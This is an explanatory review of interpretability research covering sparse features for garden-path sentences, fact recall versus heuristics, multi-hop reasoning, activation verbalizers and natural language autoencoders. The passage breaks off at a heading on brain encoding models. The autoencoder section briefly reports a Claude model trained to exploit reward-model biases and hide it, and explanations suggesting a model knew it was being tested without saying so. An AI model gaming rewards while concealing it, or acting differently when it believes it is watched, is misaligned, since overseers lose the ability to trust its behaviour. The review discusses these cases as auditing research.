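Most of the features were in the early layers and responded to a single word. One, active only on "the", affected the choice between the comma and "was", though "the" is no evidence for either reading. Other features had no clear interpretation, and some were active on almost all text. The researchers suggest that these could work like a prior, pushing the prediction the same way whatever the sentence contains.

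The later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. One feature was active where a subordinate clause could end. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" on the first reading and at "signed" on the second, so this feature is directly relevant to choosing between the two readings.

Hanna and Mueller tested their labels by changing the features. They turned the end-of-clause features up at "signed". At "bill", they turned the subject features up and turned the object and end-of-clause features off. If the labels were right, the model should treat "the bill" as the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M did switch its preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference in the "guitarist" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the switch.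 The results held on a larger set with almost 8,000 sentences of each type.

The changes in Gemma 2 were less tidy. In the "guitarist" sentences, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and that of "was" fell to one billionth. This reversed the preference between the two, as predicted, but the model now gave nearly all the probability to other continuations.

The labelled features are also only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller calculated how much of the model's preference these features accounted for, using a formula from Marks and colleagues in which 1 means that the chosen features reproduce the full model's preference. In Pythia-70M, the score was 0.20 for the "guitarist" sentences and 3.48 for the "politician" sentences. The second score means that the chosen features produced a preference about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably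 because the search had missed features that counteract it. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma 2. The experiment shows that these models use grammatical features, but not how much the choice depends on them rather than on word detectors and other cues.

### Two readings at once

In Pythia-70M, ambiguous sentences activated features for both readings, and on average more than half of the features for each reading were active. This is closer to the graded expectations of surprisal theory than to guessing one structure and keeping it until the text contradicts it.

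Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to identify the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun. The probes gave some probability to both readings, but they often did so even for the unambiguous versions, where only one reading was possible, so they add little support for the same conclusion. Even when features for both readings are active, the model may not treat the readings as mutually exclusive, and the researchers leave open whether it recognises the ambiguity.

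### Questions about the finished sentence

People often keep the first reading of a garden path sentence after the rest of the sentence rules it out. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", someone fed the chicken to the boy, and the boy smiled. Many people still say yes when asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?"

Hanna and Mueller asked both models questions of this kind. Pythia-70M scored 50%, which is chance, because it tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma 2 correctly answered 83% of the questions about "guitarist" sentences and 71% of those about "politician" sentences.

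The features that mattered for Gemma 2's answers had almost no overlap with those that had mattered for the next word. The overlap was zero for the "guitarist" sentences and 0.2% for the "politician" sentences. If the model had worked out the structure while processing the sentence, it could have used the same subject and object features to answer the question. Removing the ten features that most favoured either reading of each sentence type changed the accuracy on that type's questions by at most two percentage points, or one question out of 48.

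Gemma 2 didn't seem to build new grammatical features for the questions either. Many of the most influential features made "Yes" or "No" more likely, and some of these were active on phrases such as "Of course". A feature that promotes "Yes" can't explain how the model told the questions apart, so it must have used something else, possibly a shortcut. In the example about the boy, "Did the boy smile?" is true and uses the sentence's last verb, while "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is false and uses the first. A model that answered "Yes" only to questions about the last verb would get both right without identifying who fed whom. Hanna and Mueller don't rule out that Gemma 2 reanalyses the sentence through features their search missed.

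The same model can use sentence structure for one purpose and apparently not for another. Predicting the next word well is therefore poor evidence that a model will use a sentence's structure when asked what the sentence means.

### Where was Astrid Lindgren born?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored that fact about the children's author. Or it may have relied on her Swedish-sounding name, or made a lucky guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a procedure for collecting clear examples of each case, and applies it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

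The first of the procedure's three tests is whether the model is completing a fact at all. After "was born in", a place name counts as a fact completion, but "the" doesn't. For comparison, the researchers took 1,000 openings of Wikipedia sentences where the next word was unlikely to be a name or number, such as "Benjamin later joined a number of". They call these generic language modelling.

The second test is whether the model is confident in its answer. Saynova and colleagues reworded each statement in at least five ways, using phrases such as "is originally from" and "originated from". They treated an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. They treated it as a guess if it was in the top three for only one wording and the subject was too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

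The third test is whether a surface cue could have produced the answer. There were three kinds of cue:

- **The name.** The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:". If the answer was among its top ten predictions, the name could have suggested it.
- **The wording.** They replaced the name with "He", "She" or "It". If the answer was still among the top ten, the model might not have needed the name at all.
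- **Overlap.** They checked whether the answer repeated part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL wrote that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".

A confident answer counted as using a heuristic, or rule of thumb, if it matched one of these cues and the subject was invented, since the model can't have memorised facts about someone who doesn't exist. A confident answer counted as exact recall if it was correct, matched none of the cues, and concerned a real subject with a frequently viewed Wikipedia page.

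These rules discard doubtful cases instead of classifying them. They would probably discard "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", because she is a real person and her name suggests the answer. PRISM therefore provides examples of recall and of heuristics, but it can't be used to determine how a model completes the sentence about Lindgren.

The filters also miss some cues, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples of exact recall is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore", and Ong is a common surname in Singapore.

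### Causal tracing

To find out where in the model each kind of answer comes from, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It takes three runs. The first is normal. In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, here "Astrid Lindgren", makes the answer less likely. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation to its normal value. The effect of that activation is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

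effect = (P(answer, restored) − P(answer, noisy)) ÷ |P(answer, normal) − P(answer, noisy)|

Suppose "Sweden" has a probability of 0.6 in the normal run and 0.1 in the noisy run, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4. This recovers 0.3 of the 0.5 that was lost, an effect of 60%. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the answer depends on the subject.

Saynova and colleagues also blocked the last token's attention to the subject over several layers at a time and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The table gives examples and results for GPT-2 XL. The tracing results are for the small network in each layer.

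| Kind of completion | Example | Where restoring the small networks had most effect | Largest fall when attention to the subject was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of other" | Late layers, last token | 7% |
| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia" (in fact, Berlin) | Late layers, last token | 40% |
| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of Japan" | No single place | Little or none |
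| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore" | Middle layers, end of the subject | 80% |

Exact recall was the only kind with a clear peak at the end of the subject. This fits an earlier hypothesis that the small networks in the middle layers store facts. Under this hypothesis, when the model reaches the end of "Thomas Ong", these networks add the stored facts about him, and attention later carries the relevant part to the last token.

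Guesses depend more on late processing at the last token, where the model seems to combine the subject and the wording into a plausible answer. Causal tracing found no decisive location for heuristics, but the logit lens often revealed the final answer in the output of the small networks at the last token, which suggests that heuristics also arise there.

One heuristic is to infer "Japan" from a Japanese-sounding name. A model that does this has to use the name, so blocking attention to it should matter. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two main cues, they found that blocking attention to the subject made answers based on the wording more likely and answers based on the name slightly less likely. Both effects were in the expected direction, but the researchers can't yet explain why they were so small.

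Another weakness of the comparison is that all the subjects in the heuristics set are invented, while all those in the exact recall set are well known. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how familiar the subject is. The patterns don't show what happens when a model has stored facts about a real person but could also guess from the person's name.

### How pooling misleads

Saynova and colleagues then mixed the three kinds of factual completion for GPT-2 XL, using 330 examples of exact recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesses. The average over all 1,000 again peaked in the middle layers at the end of the subject. From that average alone, a reader would conclude that GPT-2 XL completes facts by recalling them there, although 67% of the examples weren't exact recall.

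One strong group is enough to produce such an average. Suppose restoring an activation recovers 60% of the lost probability for exact recall and 10% for each of the other two kinds. The average is about 27%, which could easily be the highest point on the map. The problem gets worse if researchers average the raw gains in probability instead of the shares recovered. A confident answer that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 then counts ten times as much as an uncertain one that rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and exact recall tends to produce the more confident answers.

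Earlier work had kept only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL on which Meng and colleagues had based their conclusion. A surface cue could explain 510 of them, and only about 478 were likely to be exact recall, so a correct answer isn't enough to establish that a model recalled a fact. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that the mixture of answers produced the earlier result, and their own examples of exact recall support that result.

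The tracing results might eventually help to sort individual answers by type. A small classifier given only these results identified the right type out of four between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, however, it labelled about one in five examples of exact recall as heuristics.

### Two facts in one question

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Researchers call Wonder the bridge entity because he connects the two facts and the question doesn't name him.

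Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately. For the first, they checked whether a description of Wonder made the model recall him more strongly than a description of someone else did. For the second, they increased this internal recall and checked whether the model then made better use of its stored facts about him. For some types of question, they found strong evidence that models used both steps, and did so in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

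A model can also answer a two-step question without working out the intermediate fact. One such question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so a model could answer "the United States" from her name alone. To rule this out, researchers need questions whose subject and answer don't appear together in the training text, and they have to check that the rest of the question doesn't give the answer away.

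In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. The successes are good evidence that models can combine facts internally, since no training text could have linked the invented subject to the answer. The failures suggest that a model can learn two facts without being able to combine them.

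### From Dallas to Austin

In its 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to VentureBeat, the model first activated features for "Texas" and then used them to arrive at "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Simply disrupting the "Texas" features would be unlikely to produce that answer.

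The attribution graph also contained a shortcut, a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas", so the model used two routes to the same answer. For a question like this one, it may make more sense to ask how much each route contributes than whether the model reasons or takes a shortcut. The switch to "Sacramento" shows that the route through the state could outweigh the shortcut in this case.

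*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a model retrieves the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones. Its experiments suggest that the last token can pick up information about the final answer in early layers, and that this "intuition-like" recall influences the model's answer. The researchers present this interpretation as a hypothesis. They tested only relatively small models and could not run models with 70 billion parameters.

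### Why two known facts may not combine

Models often fail on two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a model retrieved the right answer to the first step, but its higher layers often failed to use it.

One likely reason is the order of the layers. If a model works out "Texas" only in a late layer, the token has already passed the layers that retrieve facts about Texas. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested designs that get around this. They used artificial text and asked questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard model answered almost none of them correctly. A looped model, which runs the text through its layers more than once, did no better, so a second pass alone was not enough.

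Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, as if someone had typed the word. Two of the three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. But when Zhang and Chen trained the models to predict every token, the way ordinary language models are trained, accuracy rose and then fell. The models could still recall both facts afterwards, but the second step had stopped working.

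Combining facts is hard for a model even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years and, for each of them, another person born in the same year. The model must give the birth year of one of these other people, so it has to identify who shares that person's birth year and then find the year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

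The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored about 50%. A model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score, because 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.5. Most of the models' advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones and had to answer without writing out any steps. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" receives "Texas" as an ordinary token when it continues, so it can then look up the capital as a single fact. Zhang and Chen built a similar mechanism into their looped models.

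## Do tools that describe activations in words read them or guess?

A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation from another model, called the target, and describes it in ordinary English. Unlike a probe, it can mention things that nobody thought to look for. But it has learned which text is likely, so it can write a convincing description that isn't based on the activation.

Suppose the target has just processed the name "Astrid Lindgren", and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country she comes from. If the verbalizer answers "Sweden", it may have read the country from the activation, or it may have read only the name and supplied the country from what it learned in its own training. In the second case, the answer shows only which text the target received, and the researcher already has that text.

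*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two well-known kinds of verbalizer provide privileged information, meaning information about a model that researchers can get from its internal states but not by prompting it.

### Two kinds of verbalizer

Patchscopes needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Researchers insert the target's activation for one token into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", then let it continue the text. They usually repeat this for every layer of the verbalizer and count the result as correct if any output contains the answer.

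Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) feeds one layer's activations for every token in a text into the verbalizer's first layer, and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The training questions have known answers, for example because the text included an instruction on how the target should behave.

### A baseline without activations

Li and colleagues used questions from earlier tests of verbalizers, in six categories such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, either Llama 3 or Mistral's Ministral. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model received the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

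| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with privileged information should have beaten the baseline. That isn't clear, because a copy of Llama 3 that perfectly read another copy's knowledge of currencies would have no more information about them than the baseline. LIT must have read at least the country's name from the activations. But a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge and one that reads only the name should score about the same on these questions, so good scores are no evidence of privileged information.

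LIT scored no higher than 0.20 in any category when Ministral interpreted Llama 3's activations. A verbalizer from a different family of models may therefore not be a better test, even though its knowledge would differ more from the target's.

### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues next tested whether recovering the text would be enough to answer the questions. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama 3's activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered each question from the reconstructed text alone.

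With activations from every token, this two-step system averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as LIT. With a single token's activation, it averaged about 0.3 using the better of two reconstruction models. That is less than Patchscopes' 0.38, but Patchscopes had one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer. With a single attempt, using an activation from layer 15, Patchscopes averaged about 0.1.

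A verbalizer could therefore do about as well as these two by inferring the text and answering from what it learned in its own training. To test whether verbalizers do this, Li and colleagues needed facts that only one of the two models had learned.

### Facts that only one model knows

They invented people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. The verbalizer did not see this material. In one version, the attributes suited the people's names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. These are the results for country of origin with Llama 3:

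| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 does not hold up when the attributes are shuffled so that they no longer suit the names. The shuffled version is a cue conflict test, because the person's name suggests one country and the target has learned another. Li and colleagues compared the verbalizers' answers with both sets of attributes and found that they matched the original set better than the one the target had learned, which means the verbalizers were mostly guessing from the name.

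The zeros in the bottom row are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, but it may not have represented them in the first 15 layers, the only ones Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer. In a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, a simple probe identified the right answer only 18% to 38% of the time, so there may have been little for a verbalizer to read.

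The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up people but gave it activations from a target that hadn't been trained on them. Patchscopes still averaged 0.37 across the six attributes and LIT 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 when the target had been trained on them too. Lucky guesses could account for some of the correct answers, because there were few options. But if the verbalizers had been getting the facts from the target's activations, their scores should have fallen when the target hadn't been trained on those facts.

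These experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may read activations better. Both kinds of verbalizer also answer a specific question, which gives them something to guess from.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer kind of verbalizer works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. The better the reconstruction, the higher the verbalizer's reward:

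reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The researchers train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, they train the reconstructor to recover activations from the explanations the verbalizer currently writes. No one has to label the activations.

They report the overall quality of reconstruction as the share of variance explained:

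share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A system that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

When the verbalizer and reconstructor both started as copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking" about at the end of each one. Claude never saw the activations, so its descriptions were educated guesses based on the text. Before the main training, the researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for departing too far from the verbalizer's initial style helped keep the explanations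 readable.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain. Explanations for three Claude models became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for instance, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results don't establish that the explanations contain information that couldn't be inferred from the text.

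Some of the case studies are more persuasive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

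They also tested explanations by editing them. In the system prompt, they told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and in the user message they asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token's activation, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. About half the time, a similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a rhyme the model had planned.

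The reward experiment is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce that behaviour through Claude's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also question whether the experiment reveals a belief. The edit may have the same effect as adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. The experiment would still show that the activation influences the answer, but the activation could represent an instruction or a leaning towards certain numbers rather than a belief.

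In another test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained this version on documents about a fictitious academic paper that listed the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents that could use the autoencoder's explanations identified the cause without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools.

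This is useful for auditing, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the fictitious paper too. Like the verbalizers trained on made-up people, it could have added that knowledge itself. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. This suggests that the activations did matter, because a verbalizer that drew only on its own knowledge should have been less sensitive to the choice of layer.

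The hardest explanations to check are those about what a model believes. On 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, the explanations for more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses suggested that it knew it was being tested. On seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial wording or exam-style formatting would produce the same pattern. The activations evidently differ between tests and ordinary use, but these comparisons don't show that the difference is a belief about being tested.

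### Invented details

The explanations also contain many false statements about the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

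They found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly constant during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained similar systems on three open models and found that it rose as reconstruction improved, even though the explanations became more useful for answering questions about the text. By the end of training, the text contradicted or failed to support 78% to 84% of the claims in the explanations. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the figure was 76% to 93%.

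In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the passage as being about someone's real name, but it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, then gave the surname as Scott Gellell, and finally called him Tracy Ellzell. The wrong surnames all contain "ell", as "Grizzell" does, so the verbalizer may have picked up a fragment of the name and guessed the rest.

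Lek and colleagues cite a summer 2026 replication that found a similar decline in accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge rated 21% of the claims as true of the text after the warm start but 7.6% at the end of training. When the warm start used deliberately false descriptions, the finished system reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its claims were false.

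### Does the reconstruction depend on the details?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in explanations from Anthropic's autoencoder for the same Qwen model by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often misses information that the activation contains. But the reconstruction stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and got much worse when he hid their content words, which suggests that it depended mainly on the general subject.

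Many of the details may not have been available to the verbalizer. After correcting for chance, Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from the activations about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed descriptions can fill in the missing details from its language prior. If so, it is guessing, much as a reader does when filling in blurred words from context.

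Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared two abilities that a good reconstruction score can confuse: identifying which activation an explanation describes, and telling a true account of that activation from a false one. He used 40 conversations and another released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To score an account, he ran it through the reconstructor and measured how close the result was to the real activation:

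score = cosine similarity between ĥ and h

Each conversation's own explanation beat the explanations of eight other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model write altered versions that changed one, two or four claims and kept the rest of the wording almost the same. One version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. With one changed claim, it won 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

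The geometry explains why such a small change hardly matters. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error would be roughly:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for rival explanations with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, and the explanation of a different conversation added almost 24. Rewording an explanation therefore worsened its score more than making one of its claims false.

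Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in explanations from a released Qwen autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted by the text. If many of the original claims were false, many comparisons were between two false claims, and a result near 50% is unsurprising. The experiment may underestimate how well the reconstructor can recognise a true claim, but it still shows that a system can identify activations perfectly while changes to individual claims barely affect its score.

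### Why reconstruction doesn't reward truth

The reward depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, so a claim earns reward if it improves the match, whether or not it is true. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty can help the reconstructor because it still identifies the dynasty the text is about.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could even learn a shared code in which words don't have their usual meanings. If the verbalizer always wrote "copyright" when the text was about trademarks, the reconstructor could learn to turn "copyright" into the activation for trademarks. The reconstruction would then be excellent, although the explanation was false every time.

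Dingeto found codes of this kind in small systems trained on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where he knew what each activation should contain. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. When he switched to a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to affect it.

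The released systems don't seem to depend much on private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. Denamganaï found that a typical paraphrase by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of a different conversation did. The false claims these systems make are more likely to be loose descriptions of the right subject than parts of a private code.

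Claims about what a model is doing have an even weaker link to the reward. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then have little effect on the score.

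There is some evidence that the reward favours truth indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this if the reward depended on closeness to the activation, since true claims are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the text, so their result does not support claims about the model's reasoning.

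### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward. They point out that an ordinary reconstruction reward can miss useful information because the reconstructor has to give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and all four vectors have length 1. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right are opposites, so if the reconstructor predicts "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation halves the number of possibilities without increasing the reward.

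Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor use the explanation to remove it. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" makes it easier to recover the original. The reward combines the results at many noise levels, so an explanation can raise the reward by ruling out possibilities even when it leaves their average unchanged.

| Target model | False or unsupported claims, standard training | Flow-NLA | Text classification, standard training | Flow-NLA |
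|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer false or unsupported claims than those from standard training and were about as useful for classifying the text. They were slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a user. Most of their claims still lacked support, because Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in such claims that standard training causes after the warm start. Its reward, like the original one, doesn't check the explanation against the text.

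### Making the target easier to read

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The verbalizer raised its reward by restructuring its sentences, and its individual claims mattered no more than before. He then changed the target instead, with a method he calls RECAP. While the target learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations:

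total loss = prediction loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the second goal counts. The target also adjusts to lower the classifiers' loss, so it learns to keep those facts readable. Dingeto then trained new probes and verbalizers to test whether this had worked.

In the artificial texts, the new verbalizers' descriptions gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The target's average surprisal rose by only 0.001 in natural-log units. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text. New probes recovered the chosen content well, but the verbalizer's descriptions gave it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. Without RECAP, they almost never did.

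The probes checked claims more accurately than the verbalizer made them. With RECAP, a probe scored true claims higher than false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. When Dingeto edited explanations to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the figure was 95% with RECAP and 51% without it.

RECAP therefore lets developers verify explanations, but only for content they choose before they train the model. It also requires changing the target model, so it can't check a finished model as it is. A main attraction of verbalizers is that they can describe something unexpected, and RECAP can't check those claims.

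### Controls for a verbalizer

A verbalizer should at least do better than a copy of itself that sees only the text. As the results with currencies show, this comparison is informative only if the target and the verbalizer have learned different things. Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the two models answer differently given the same input. If adding the target's activations changes the verbalizer's answer to match the target's, the verbalizer is probably reading the answer from them. Researchers could also use facts that only one of the models was trained recently enough to learn.

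Explanations should also distinguish between texts on the same topic. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate language model had to answer who lent the book, given an explanation of either the right sentence or the other one. After the warm start, the right explanation typically made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred training steps, that ratio rose to between three and eleven. So these verbalizers get more from an activation than its general topic, even though they invent many details.

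Individual claims need a separate test that compares a true claim with a false one that is equally specific and fluent. Researchers have to verify the true claim, and they shouldn't use the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer as the judge. Denamganaï adds that an activation can give an advantage over the text only on questions that can't be settled from the text. A verbalizer that correctly reports "trademark" has passed a basic check, but anyone could have found that word in the conversation.

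To support a claim about what the target model is doing, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. The edit shouldn't contain the expected output. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might only make "mouse" more likely, whereas changing "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem when the expected output is odd numbers, because the edit doesn't mention them. The test should also separate the explanation from the closest alternatives. For example, a model might treat a request as a test because it believes it is being tested or because it reacts to exam-style formatting. To tell which, researchers can lay out a real request like an exam and give the model good evidence that the request is real. The model should respond differently if it was acting on the belief, but not if it was reacting to the formatting.

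## Do models match brain activity because both predict?

Researchers have also used language models' activations to predict recordings of human brain activity. These predictions are so accurate that some neuroscientists think brains and models process language in the same way, by predicting the next word. Others think that brains and models represent many of the same features of language, and that learning to predict words is only one way to acquire them.

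### From activations to brain recordings

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's activations. Researchers record people's brain activity while they listen to a story, then run the transcript through the language model. For each place in the brain, they fit an equation:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is one of the numbers in the activation, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit part of the story. They then use the same weights to predict responses to the rest of the story and correlate these predictions with the actual recordings. Brain recordings are noisy, so many studies divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach:

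score = correlation on held-out text ÷ noise ceiling

The type of recording affects what researchers can learn from an encoding model. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. It locates activity precisely but takes only one image every second or two. Electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, can track activity millisecond by millisecond.

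### The case for prediction

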